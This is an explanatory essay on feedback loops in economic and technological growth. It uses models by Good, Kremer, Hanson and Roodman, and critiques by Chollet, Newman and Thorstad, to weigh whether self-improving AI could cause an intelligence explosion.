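# Feedback Loops, Steady Growth and the Case For and Against an Intelligence Explosion

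## Growth rates, feedback loops and what an intelligence explosion would be

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build even better ones, and capabilities rise faster and faster. The idea goes back to the early 1960s. It depends on a feedback loop, in which the output of a process later becomes an input to it.

Loops of that kind are far older than computers, since better tools have always helped people make better tools. Yet economists find long periods in which the growth rate stays close to constant. Some writers conclude from this that self-improving AI will not bring a sudden acceleration either. Others answer that the old loop ran through human researchers, whose minds never sped up, and that AI would change this. The dispute is about how strong the loop is, which its existence alone does not settle. Defining "strong"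 takes a little arithmetic.

### Good's argument and its missing step

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

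Good had told a longer version three years before, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Suppose engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they could probably build one to match a baby, and "a further small percentage increase in cost" would get them to the baby Newton. People would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage Good expected an explosive development in science, by which he meant one far faster than any science had ever seen. (His guess for the date was 1978.)

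Both versions go straight from "can design a better machine" to "explosion". The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good takes for granted that the process repeats, with the first AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on. But repetition alone is not enough for an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better still, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine in this series designs a better one, forever, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

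So the argument needs a premise about how large the gains are and how long each one takes. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, collects later writers' attempts to supply one. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), wrote of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning what a mind gains by working on better algorithms or faster computers, and he presented the subject as an open problem.

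In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to the word "unquestionably" in Good's sentence. The explosion may not happen if returns diminish, so that each improvement takes more research effort than the last. It may also not happen if the loop runs into a bottleneck, an input that nothing else can easily replace and that limits output however abundant the other inputs become.

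Good saw part of the difficulty. In the 1962 essay he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it has none. The volume's editor added a bracketed note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. This is an early form of the diminishing-returns objection, and Good's argument as he wrote it contains no answer.

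### Feedback strength

A growth rate is the proportional change in a quantity per unit of time, such as 3% a year. Something that grows at a constant 3% a year adds more each year, because the 3% applies to a larger amount. This is exponential growth, which is what people usually mean by steady growth.

Feedback strength, E, is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when the level of technology, A, rises by 1%, counting all feedback loops and holding outside inputs fixed.

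Counting all loops matters because technology can help along several routes at once. Better AI algorithms may directly make the next algorithmic discovery easier, and they also produce more capable AI systems, which can do some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the effects along each route, then add the results. In an invented example, 1% better algorithms raise AI capabilities by 2%, and each 1% gain in capabilities raises the flow of improvements by 0.3%, so that route contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to E. Adding a direct effect of 0.3 would bring E to 0.9.

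"Holding outside inputs fixed" separates the loop's effect from the effect of anything people add to it. If a government doubles the number of researchers, progress speeds up because of the added researchers, not the loop. Similarly, a technology can grow steadily with E well below 1 as long as people keep adding researchers, as in the economist Charles Jones's growth model.

Growth speeds up if E is above 1 and slows down if E is below 1. When the level of technology doubles, the flow of improvements must also double to keep the growth rate constant. If E is below 1, the flow less than doubles and the growth rate falls. If E is 1, the flow doubles and the growth rate stays constant. If E is above 1, the flow more than doubles and the growth rate rises, even without added outside inputs.

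As a formula this is

dA/dt = kA^E

where dA/dt is the flow of improvements and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. (Ord uses the same equation and writes r for the exponent.) Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(E−1), and the three cases follow from whether the exponent E−1 is negative, zero or positive.

Take a technology that starts out growing at 3% a year, compounded continuously, and give it three different feedback strengths:

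| | E = 0.5 | E = 1 | E = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate at the start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Growth rate after technology doubles | 2.1% | 3% | 4.2% |
| Growth rate after it doubles again | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
| Years for the first doubling | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Years for the second doubling | 39 | 23 | 14 |
| Level after 60 years (start = 1) | 3.6 | 6 | 100 |

In the E = 0.5 column, technology keeps rising without limit, but its growth rate dwindles. The three paths also stay close together for a long time. After ten years technology has risen by about 32%, 35% and 38%, so with slightly noisy data it would be hard to tell which path it was on.

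### Why no one takes the infinity literally

With E at 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the first four take about 20, 14, 10 and 7 years. These intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into about 67 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite level of technology. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. At year 66, technology is at 10,000 times its starting level, and all the remaining growth happens in the last eight months.

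Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to reach infinity. People who use these models typically think the equation will stop matching reality before then. Cunningham quotes David Roodman, whose model of long-run economic history also runs to infinity, as saying, "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big." Exponential models also stop matching reality eventually. A population grows exponentially until it crowds its habitat, then levels off in an S-curve. An intelligence explosion could level off in the same way because of the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or a lack of the right training data. Ord argues that the formula can still be useful, because if growth levels off only after capabilities have risen a millionfold, the formula will have described the part people care about.

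A second reason for caution is that the infinity depends on the exact form of the equation. In dA/dt = kA^E, any E above 1, however slightly, leads to a singularity. Ord shows that other equations give a growth rate that rises without limit but stays finite at every date. One is dA/dt = A log A, in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level. Or suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continues, growth keeps accelerating, but the measure never becomes infinite. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already named the two cases. In a "Type I" growth explosion, growth rates rise without bound but remain finite at any moment, while in a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Ord thinks Type II is much harder to get, partly because going once around a real feedback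 loop takes time.

The value of E also depends on what A measures. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given capability. By one simple measure, training a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, became 700 times more efficient between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency has natural units but intelligence does not, which Ord illustrates with chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating scale. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Linear growth corresponds to an E of 0 and exponential growth to an E of 1. A claim that AI progress has an E above 1 therefore means little without a stated scale.

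### Four claims that run together

Many people in the current debate use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, but they mean very different things by it. In a note, researchers at METR found that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement, some only to feedback strong enough to give faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to fully autonomous development. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic use it in the last sense, for a system that can design and develop its own successor unaided. Clark has since distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies. Ord's usage is the broadest and the easiest to work with. He uses RSI to mean AI contributing to the making of better AI, whether humans still do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether or not progress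 accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid using the phrase as a technical term and open their paper with a table of narrower definitions. These definitions help distinguish four claims.

*A feedback loop exists.* This claim is true but nearly uninformative. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably feed back into their own improvement, and that AI has done so for a long time. Researchers have used AI to find better methods for training neural networks and faster ways to multiply matrices, and to write code for new AI systems. All of these uses are compatible with an E of 0.2.

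*AI research is fully automated.* Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as the point at which AI can autonomously make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. They add that a company or regulator might still keep humans in the job. Even complete automation leaves E open, because each doubling could still take longer than the last in a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. Good's argument leaves out this possibility, and Cunningham and colleagues note that some later writers have also treated full automation as sufficient for E.

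*Progress is faster.* In the formula, this can be a rise in k with no change in E. If a new tool triples the flow of improvements overnight, a technology that was growing at 3% a year now grows at 9%. If E is 0.5, the growth rate starts to fall at once and is back at 3% about 44 years later, when technology has reached nine times its starting level. People living through the first few years would see a dramatic speedup, but the feedback loop would not be sustaining it. More money or more chips can produce the same effect without any help from AI.

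*Progress accelerates by itself.* Self-sustaining acceleration means that the growth rate rises as technology advances, even though outside inputs such as human labour and computing power stay fixed. This happens when E is above 1. It does not strictly require full automation, since a fixed number of human researchers with ever better AI could in principle meet the condition. The acceleration also may not last, because E can change as technology advances. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" when AI is good at improving only some parts of the process. For example, if a piece of software already runs at 50% of the efficiency the hardware allows, AI can double its efficiency only once, and that source of acceleration then ends.

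An intelligence explosion is a large and rapid self-sustaining acceleration of AI capabilities, caused by AI improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Good required only progress faster than any science had seen. The mathematical test can be too lenient as well as too strict. A technology that starts growing at 3% a year with an E of 1.01 accelerates by itself and passes the test, but after its first doubling it is growing at only 3.02% a year, and it would take more than 3,300 years to reach infinity.

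## How past technology has fed further progress

Long before computers, people learned from earlier discoveries, worked with better tools and spent part of their growing wealth on research. For most of history, better harvests also supported larger populations, which had more ideas. Each of these loops adds to feedback strength, E. The population loop was probably the strongest by far, but it has stopped working in most of the world.

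### What goes round the loops

Knowledge feeds back when one discovery makes the next easier. A chemist with a periodic table has fewer combinations to try, and an engineer who knows mechanics can work out the load on a bridge before building it. Some inventions help nearly all the others. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) cites the printing press and the World Wide Web, which let other ideas spread faster.

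But a larger stock of knowledge can slow the search for new ideas as well as help it, because once people have found the easy results, only harder ones remain. Economists combine both effects in one number, φ (phi), which is the percentage by which the flow of new ideas changes when the stock of knowledge rises by 1% and the number of researchers stays the same. φ can be negative, and it is one of the branches that add up to E.

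Tools speed up research more directly. Engineers design computer chips with software that lays out the circuits and simulates them before they are made. The software runs on earlier chips, so faster chips let engineers try more designs in a week. Even with this loop, Roodman notes that keeping up with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is getting more expensive. He adds that the world has never had more money to spend on it.

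In another loop, higher output pays for more research, which raises output further. The economist Robert Solow's growth model from the 1950s leaves this loop out. Technology in the model improves at a fixed rate that the model doesn't explain, so a rich society gets new technology no faster than a poor one. Later economists, including Paul Romer, added the loop to their models.

Roodman illustrates the link's effect with a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each stock grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first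 generation and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have doubled each generation.

Technology gets this extra multiplication because ideas are "nonrival", meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't reduce anyone else's ability to use it. A million farmers can use the same method of crop rotation at once, whereas an ox can plough only one field at a time. Inventing the method also takes the same resources however many people use it.

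### Kremer's model of food, people and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built nonrivalry into a model of the last million years. The model combines Thomas Malthus's claim that population grows until food per person falls back to near subsistence with Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon's claim that more people means more potential inventors.

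In the model, output is Y = A·p^α, where A is technology, p is population and land is fixed. Because α is below 1, adding people lowers output per head. Better technology raises output per head until population growth cancels the gain. If land's share of output, 1 − α, is one third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people at the old standard of living.

The model also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population:

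(dA/dt)/A = g·p

where g is research productivity per person. Since population follows technology, its growth rate must also be proportional to its size:

(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1 − α)]·p

When population doubles, its growth rate doubles as well, and the next doubling takes half as long. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and predicted an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke.

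Each 1% improvement in technology directly raises the flow of new technology by 1%. It also leads to 3% more people, who have 3% more ideas. In the terms of the previous section, E is therefore 1 + 3 = 4, which is very large. E would still be 3 if existing knowledge did not help new research at all. With these numbers, φ would have to fall to −2 before the acceleration stopped.

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The series starts at 125,000 people, reaches 4 million by 10,000 BC and 170 million by the year 1, and ends at 5.3 billion. He compared the growth rate in each of 37 intervals with the population at its start. In most versions of the test, growth was about half a percentage point a year faster for each extra billion people, and the fitted line ran almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. If population had no effect on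 technology, the line should have been flat.

He also used something like a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from each other. The larger regions started with more people, so they should have progressed faster. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.85 people per square kilometre. The Americas came second with 0.36, and Australia had 0.026. Tasmanians, who lived at a density similar to Australia's, lacked even bone needles and spear-throwers. The last people on Flinders Island had died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

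Kremer puts the probability of this exact ranking arising by chance at 1 in 120. I would not rely on that number, since it treats land area as the only possible cause of the ranking. The regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate, and five cases are too few to separate these causes. The simple model also predicts less than a sixth of the estimated population density in the Americas. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that technology improves at the same pace regardless of population size.

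### The demographic transition

The feedback loop from food to people was limited by how fast human populations can grow. Once technology improved faster than population could follow, income per person began to rise. At first richer people had more surviving children, but later they had fewer. Kremer lists several reasons from the literature, including that higher wages make time spent raising children more costly and that more education tends to lower fertility. This fall in births as income rises is the core of the demographic transition.

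World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman. The average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Extra output now mostly raises living standards instead of population, so the feedback loop through population is broken.

Kremer looks for values that fit both the old pattern and modern growth, assuming that modern technology grows at 2% a year and population at 1%. He gets a φ of 0.4 and finds that 1% more people raises the flow of ideas by 1.2%. In the old regime, 1% better technology brought 3% more people and therefore 3.6% more ideas, so E was 0.4 + 3.6 = 4. Without the response of population, E would have been only 0.4.

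These are round numbers, and the model has no separate research budget, so the 0.4 leaves out feedback through research spending. But the fall from 4 to 0.4 is so large that moderate errors would not change the conclusion. The same equation for research can produce accelerating growth while higher output increases population, and steady growth once it no longer does, provided population keeps growing for other reasons.

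Kremer thinks the modern record rules out a φ above 1, which would let knowledge alone sustain an acceleration. Growth in income per head rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century. If φ were above 1, growth should have kept rising, faster and faster, in the twentieth century, but it did not.

### The record in numbers

The post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, based on estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The growth rates in the last column follow from the doubling times.

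| Doubling complete by | Years it took | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.12% |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.35% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |

In Roodman's figures, output doubled again between 2000 and 2019. So the growth rate rose by a factor of more than 60 over the table's first 975 years and has not risen since.

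Total output grows when there are more people or when each person produces more. Before industrialisation, nearly all of the growth came from population. The historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output per head was $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, in 1990 dollars, a rise of 21% in fifteen centuries. Output per head in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, a rate that produces the same rise in under twelve years.

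The American figure matters because the United States has long been near the technological frontier, where a country can't grow by copying richer ones. Growth in output per head at the frontier sped up during the nineteenth century, then stayed near 2% a year from late in that century on, apart from wars and slumps. World growth went higher after 1945, partly because population was booming and poorer countries were catching up. Catching up can raise growth only until those countries reach the frontier.

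Even at the frontier, the steady growth has been in output per head rather than total output. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so if output per head kept growing at the same pace, growth in total output must have slowed.

### Hanson's sequence of modes

The growth in the table seems to accelerate gradually, but it could also have sped up in a handful of jumps. Hanson takes the second view in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He models world output since two million BC as several economies growing side by side, each at its own constant rate. A new, faster economy starts out too small to notice, so total output keeps growing at the old rate until the new economy is big enough to dominate, and then the growth rate jumps.

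Hanson's preferred version has three growth modes. The hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years, while the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years. A simpler version, which adds the economies together, needs four modes to fit the data, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year mode has no obvious interpretation, and he suspects it is there only to smooth out the industrial revolution.

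One explanation he offers for why the faster modes did not start earlier is that a new mode is impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. Fast-growing sectors appear all the time, but nearly all slow down when they become limited by the size of the rest of the economy. Very rarely, one changes the whole economy enough that it grows as fast as the sector.

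Both versions fit the data with an average error below 2%, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve. This comparison somewhat favors the modes, since each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbolic curve has at most three. Better evidence for the modes is that the four-mode version, fitted only to data up to 1900, predicts a 35-fold increase in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold increase. The preferred three-mode version does worse on this test, predicting a 22-fold increase.

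Later growth has not supported the 6.3-year doubling time. The economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he explained the gap by saying that the shift to industry was still under way and would reach its midpoint around 2020. If so, growth should have sped up over the next two decades, but output took 19 years to double.

His best-known claim is that if the next jump in the growth rate were as large as earlier ones, the new economy would double about every two weeks. He thought this could happen within a century. The claim rests on only three past jumps, including the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations, so I take it as an illustration more than a forecast. The model's more useful prediction is that growth stays steady within each mode until the next jump. On this reading, a century of steady growth is little evidence for or against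 another jump.

### Roodman's curve and the doubts about it

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, went back to a single accelerating curve and added chance to it. In rough form, his equation for world output Y is

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

where s sets the pace and δ is usually a small loss from depreciation. If B is above zero, a bigger economy tends to grow faster. Fitted to output from 10,000 BC to 2019, B comes out at 0.55, give or take about 0.1. Ignoring depreciation, each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46. With output as the measure, that is an E of 1.55.

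Roodman's model fits twelve thousand years of history well, with most of the real figures lying between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its simulated histories. When run forward from 2019, it reaches infinite output at a median date of 2047. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that economic activity depletes, output shot up and then collapsed.

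In a harder test, he fitted the model only to data before a given date, then checked where the next observation fell among the simulations. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly, without long runs of high or low values. Instead, the observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and those since 1990 were all low. So over the period that people argue about, the model underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and overestimated it in recent decades.

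A commenter on a repost of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argued that the recent miss is no great mystery, because richer people stopped turning economic progress into more children and it is normal for a model of early growth to stop working at some point. Roodman replies, in effect, that total output is a better measure than population of the capacity to innovate, and that output growth has slowed less than population growth. He also points to earlier slowdowns that ended in bursts of innovation.

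Roodman's deeper argument is that theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. When he lets output feed back into every input, including technology, constant growth almost never happens. Solow got constant growth by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates. Charles Jones has proposed steady population growth as a natural cause, but American population growth fell by three quarters while growth per head held up. The number of researchers kept rising, which may be the better explanation. So the steadiness could be temporary. I think this argument is right, but it doesn't establish whether growth will then rise or fall, and Roodman accepts that it could fall.

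The other criticism concerns the data. In his 2020 post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel questioned both the early figures and the hyperbolic fit. A commenter defending his own statistical model conceded that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics might add little to a verbal debate.

The early figures are very rough. Roodman uses error ranges of ±100% for 10,000 BC, ±75% for the year 1 and ±25% for 1700. Where he had no income estimate for a date before 1500, he assumed that income rose along with population. Most of the older population figures come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who told readers that they had "not often" pulled numbers out of the sky.

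This uncertainty affects growth rates more than levels, because each growth rate depends on two uncertain numbers. Kremer's table gives populations of 50, 170 and 425 million for 1000 BC, the year 1 and 1500. With these figures, growth slows from 0.12% a year in the first period to 0.06% in the second, although under the hyperbolic model it should have sped up. But if the population in the year 1 was 100 million, which is well within the error range, growth speeds up from 0.07% to 0.10%.

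Roodman checked whether errors in the early data would change his results. He scaled all the early figures up, then all of them down, with larger changes for older dates, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. But this test moves all the early figures in the same direction, so it can't rule out an error in the figure for a single date, like the one above. Hanson's modes depend on the same kind of evidence. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he calls the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

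No plausible error in the early data would remove the large contrast between ancient and modern growth. Even if the figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BC is wrong by a factor of two, average population growth from then to the year 1 was only between 0.03% and 0.045% a year, compared with about 2% in the 1960s. But we can't tell from the early data whether growth rose along a smooth curve or in a few jumps, and a date like 2047 depends heavily on the smooth curve. The recent slowdown relative to the curve is also well established, since modern figures are much better. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which takes the possibility of a large acceleration seriously, likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend.

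Whether growth looks steady depends on the starting date. Growth in world output has accelerated enormously since the year 1000, but American output per head has grown at a nearly constant rate since the 1870s, and growth in world output has, if anything, slowed a little since the 1960s. Most of the acceleration came while more output still led to more births. People who extrapolate from the steady period are using one in which this no longer happened in the most advanced economies.

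## The argument from steady growth against an intelligence explosion

Since the 1870s Americans have gained telephones, computers and the internet, and their output per head has kept growing at nearly the same rate. Several critics of the intelligence explosion build on facts of this kind. If enormously better tools for making tools did not speed growth up, they reason, one more such tool probably won't either. Written out step by step, the argument is:

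1. Civilisation already improves its own means of improvement.
2. Those means have become vastly better.
3. Growth has stayed constant or slowed all the same.
4. AI is one more such means.
5. So AI will probably not cause a sudden acceleration.

If feedback strength, E, had been above 1 in the modern period, the growth rate should have risen as technology advanced. It didn't, so all the modern loops together seem to have an E of 1 or less. Premise 4 is that AI will not raise E above 1.

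### Loops that levelled off

Hardly anyone disputes that technology helps to improve technology. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, the software engineer Steve Newman lists everyday feedback loops that have not led to runaway improvement. Teachers learn from other teachers. Engineers design chips with software that runs faster on better chips. A well-adapted species has a larger population and so more chances of a useful mutation, and evolution also improves its own mechanisms, such as mutation rates and mate choice.

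Newman also describes a manufacturer who puts his profits into research, which cuts his costs and raises his profits, and who keeps reinvesting until his company is building colonies on other planets. Real companies do reinvest their profits in research, but the returns are too small to produce that kind of growth. Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. Its feedback loop is weak, because it saves only $300,000 a year and needs more than 16 years to get its money back.

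Newman also claims more broadly that every such feedback loop in the planet's history must have hit a limit, because the Earth still exists in its current form. This doesn't show that an AI loop would hit its limit early. The loops behind farming and industry transformed the planet before they levelled off, and an AI loop that levelled off after a thousandfold improvement would fit the same record. Newman allows that AI could be the first real exception.

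The evidence for premise 2 is that people have come to achieve far more with much the same brains. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with tools. Human intelligence has changed little, so most of the rise in what people can do must have come from techne. Computing is the extreme case, where speed and capacity doubled about 33 times in fifty years, roughly a ten-billion-fold increase.

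Premise 3 can be the milder claim that growth stayed constant or the stronger claim that it fell, from more than 5% a year for the world economy in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. Over those decades computers, which had been better than any human at arithmetic since about 1950, took over more and more of the work of science and engineering. If machines set off an explosion by overtaking human abilities, growth should have risen gradually as they overtook one ability after another, but it fell. Slower population growth explains part of the fall, however. Growth in American output per person has slowed too, though the 1960s were an unusually fast decade to start from. The decline is therefore only weak evidence that better software has stopped helping.

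### Three conclusions of different strength

Critics who share these premises can draw very different conclusions from them.

| Conclusion | What it rules out | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI will bring no acceleration at all | Any lasting rise in the growth rate | Earlier tools never raised the growth rate, and AI is no more powerful in this respect |
| AI will bring no sudden acceleration | A jump within days, weeks or a few years | Earlier tools raised growth gradually at most, and AI will run into similar limits |
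| A sudden acceleration has a low prior probability | Nothing; it sets how much evidence people should ask for | Sudden accelerations are rare, and nobody has yet shown that AI is an exception |

In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) comes closest to ruling out any acceleration. He argues that science advances linearly, adding about as much understanding each decade as the last, although its resources grow exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he thinks physics may have advanced slightly less from 1940 to 1990 than in the previous 50 years.

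Chollet explains this by arguing that the first people in a field make the easy discoveries. To test this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with 100 units of effort, and chose whichever remaining discoveries gave the most total impact for that effort. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that science gets exponentially harder, and that the growing number of scientists only just makes up for this.

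But Chollet's three numbers do not fall exponentially. Impact drops by 61% from the first researcher to the second, but by only 21% from the second to the third. Total impact roughly follows the square root of the number of researchers. Two researchers together achieve about 1.4 times as much as one, three achieve 1.7 times as much, and four should achieve about twice as much. If the cumulative number of researchers grows exponentially, total impact therefore also grows exponentially, at half the rate, until the field starts to run out of discoveries. To get linear progress from exponential effort, Chollet needs returns to diminish faster, for example with each equal step taking twice the effort of the one before.

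The same gap affects his model of a self-improving AI. After each discovery the AI rewrites itself and works faster, but each discovery is worth less than the last by a fixed factor. The AI's total knowledge therefore never passes a ceiling, and its progress falls towards zero. If the square-root rule replaces the fixed factor, and the AI's research speed is proportional to its knowledge, its knowledge instead grows linearly, with an E of 0. Each further unit of knowledge takes effort in proportion to the knowledge the AI already has, but the AI also works faster in the same proportion.

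So the milder rule does not produce an explosion either, unless a better AI works much faster. For the growth rate to rise, 1% more knowledge would have to make the AI more than 2% faster at research. Chollet does not measure that speed-up in his post, or how quickly real discoveries get harder. He concedes that progress could be exponential at first if there are enough big discoveries to make, and he tells readers to take the model as something from "a random blog".

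Yudkowsky replied to a 2017 essay by Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In a later interview, the AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet says that he is not trying to prove anything and offers science as a good model of what a self-improving AI would do. Science produced computers and the internet, which sped science up. But he argues that speeding up one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck, an effect he calls "exponential friction". In science, a larger research community spends more time on communication, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and researchers have already run the cheap experiments.

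He also suggests that people expect linear progress and that research spending adjusts to keep it linear. This fits poorly with the rest of his argument. If he is right, funders are partly keeping the pace steady, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature. The steady pace would then be weak evidence of what happens when research effort suddenly jumps.

Hanson, the economist whose growth modes allow for another enormous speed-up, argues against a narrower claim in *The Betterness Explosion*, a 2011 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He asks the reader to imagine that someone discovers a grand theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also better at improving the theory. After a few rounds, this person is good enough at everything to take over the world.

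The story sounds silly because "betterness" is just a word for many different qualities, and nobody expects one theory to improve them all. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a similar word. An intelligent person or company has many useful mental abilities, and improving them all usually means working on them one at a time. The exception is when something has been holding them all back. For example, if a drug has left a person barely able to think, many abilities return when it wears off.

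Hanson argues against the idea that a single machine could become able to do almost anything within days or weeks. He expressly distinguishes this from the world as a whole becoming more capable at a faster rate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a later version in which one small team, with resources tiny on a global scale, finds a big innovation in software architecture and races ahead. Hanson calls this a "local" explosion. His argument hardly depends on premise 3, since he could accept that growth will speed up again and still deny that one team's machine will cause the speedup alone.

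Hanson's doubt about broad improvement has held up badly. Training larger neural networks on more data has improved translation, programming and mathematics together, without a separate theory for each. But those gains took huge amounts of computing power, which a team with tiny resources doesn't have, so his doubt about the small team has held up better.

Newman's forecast, written in the GPT-4 period, also raises doubts about a sudden explosion. He could imagine AI that matched elite human researchers doubling the pace of progress for several years. He could equally imagine it only keeping the existing pace going for longer, as new lithography machines had done for Moore's law. Either outcome is consistent with a version of premise 3 that says only that earlier tools did not cause sudden jumps.

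### How low the starting probability should be

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) defends the most modest of the three conclusions. He argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim, meaning it has a low prior probability, so people should not believe it without unusually strong evidence. He gives four further reasons for doubt, including that ideas get harder to find and that a single bottleneck can slow everything else down. He says these reasons put the burden of argument on advocates of an explosion, but do not make one physically impossible.

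The claim Thorstad has in mind is extraordinary. Its advocates typically imagine machines as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. At a steady 2% a year, the thousandfold rise would take almost 350 years. Thorstad stresses that an intelligence explosion also requires such fast growth to last, and many things grow very fast for a while and then level off, as world population is doing.

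Evidence can still overcome a low prior. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 1% chance, then sees evidence that is 20 times more likely if one is coming than if it isn't, should raise that estimate to about 17%. The prior should depend on the size of the acceleration being claimed. The growth rate of income per head roughly quadrupled over the nineteenth century, so another rise of that size would have a precedent, while a thousandfold rise in intelligence within 18 months would not. Thorstad accepts this difference and says that some weaker economic claims "merit serious consideration".

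One of Thorstad's own objections also limits what we can infer from steady growth. Chalmers defended his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater talent for design made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that the thesis will keep holding. Similarly, the steady growth since the 1870s is one stretch of a much longer curve, and critics who project it into the age of AI also need a reason to think that the same conditions will last.

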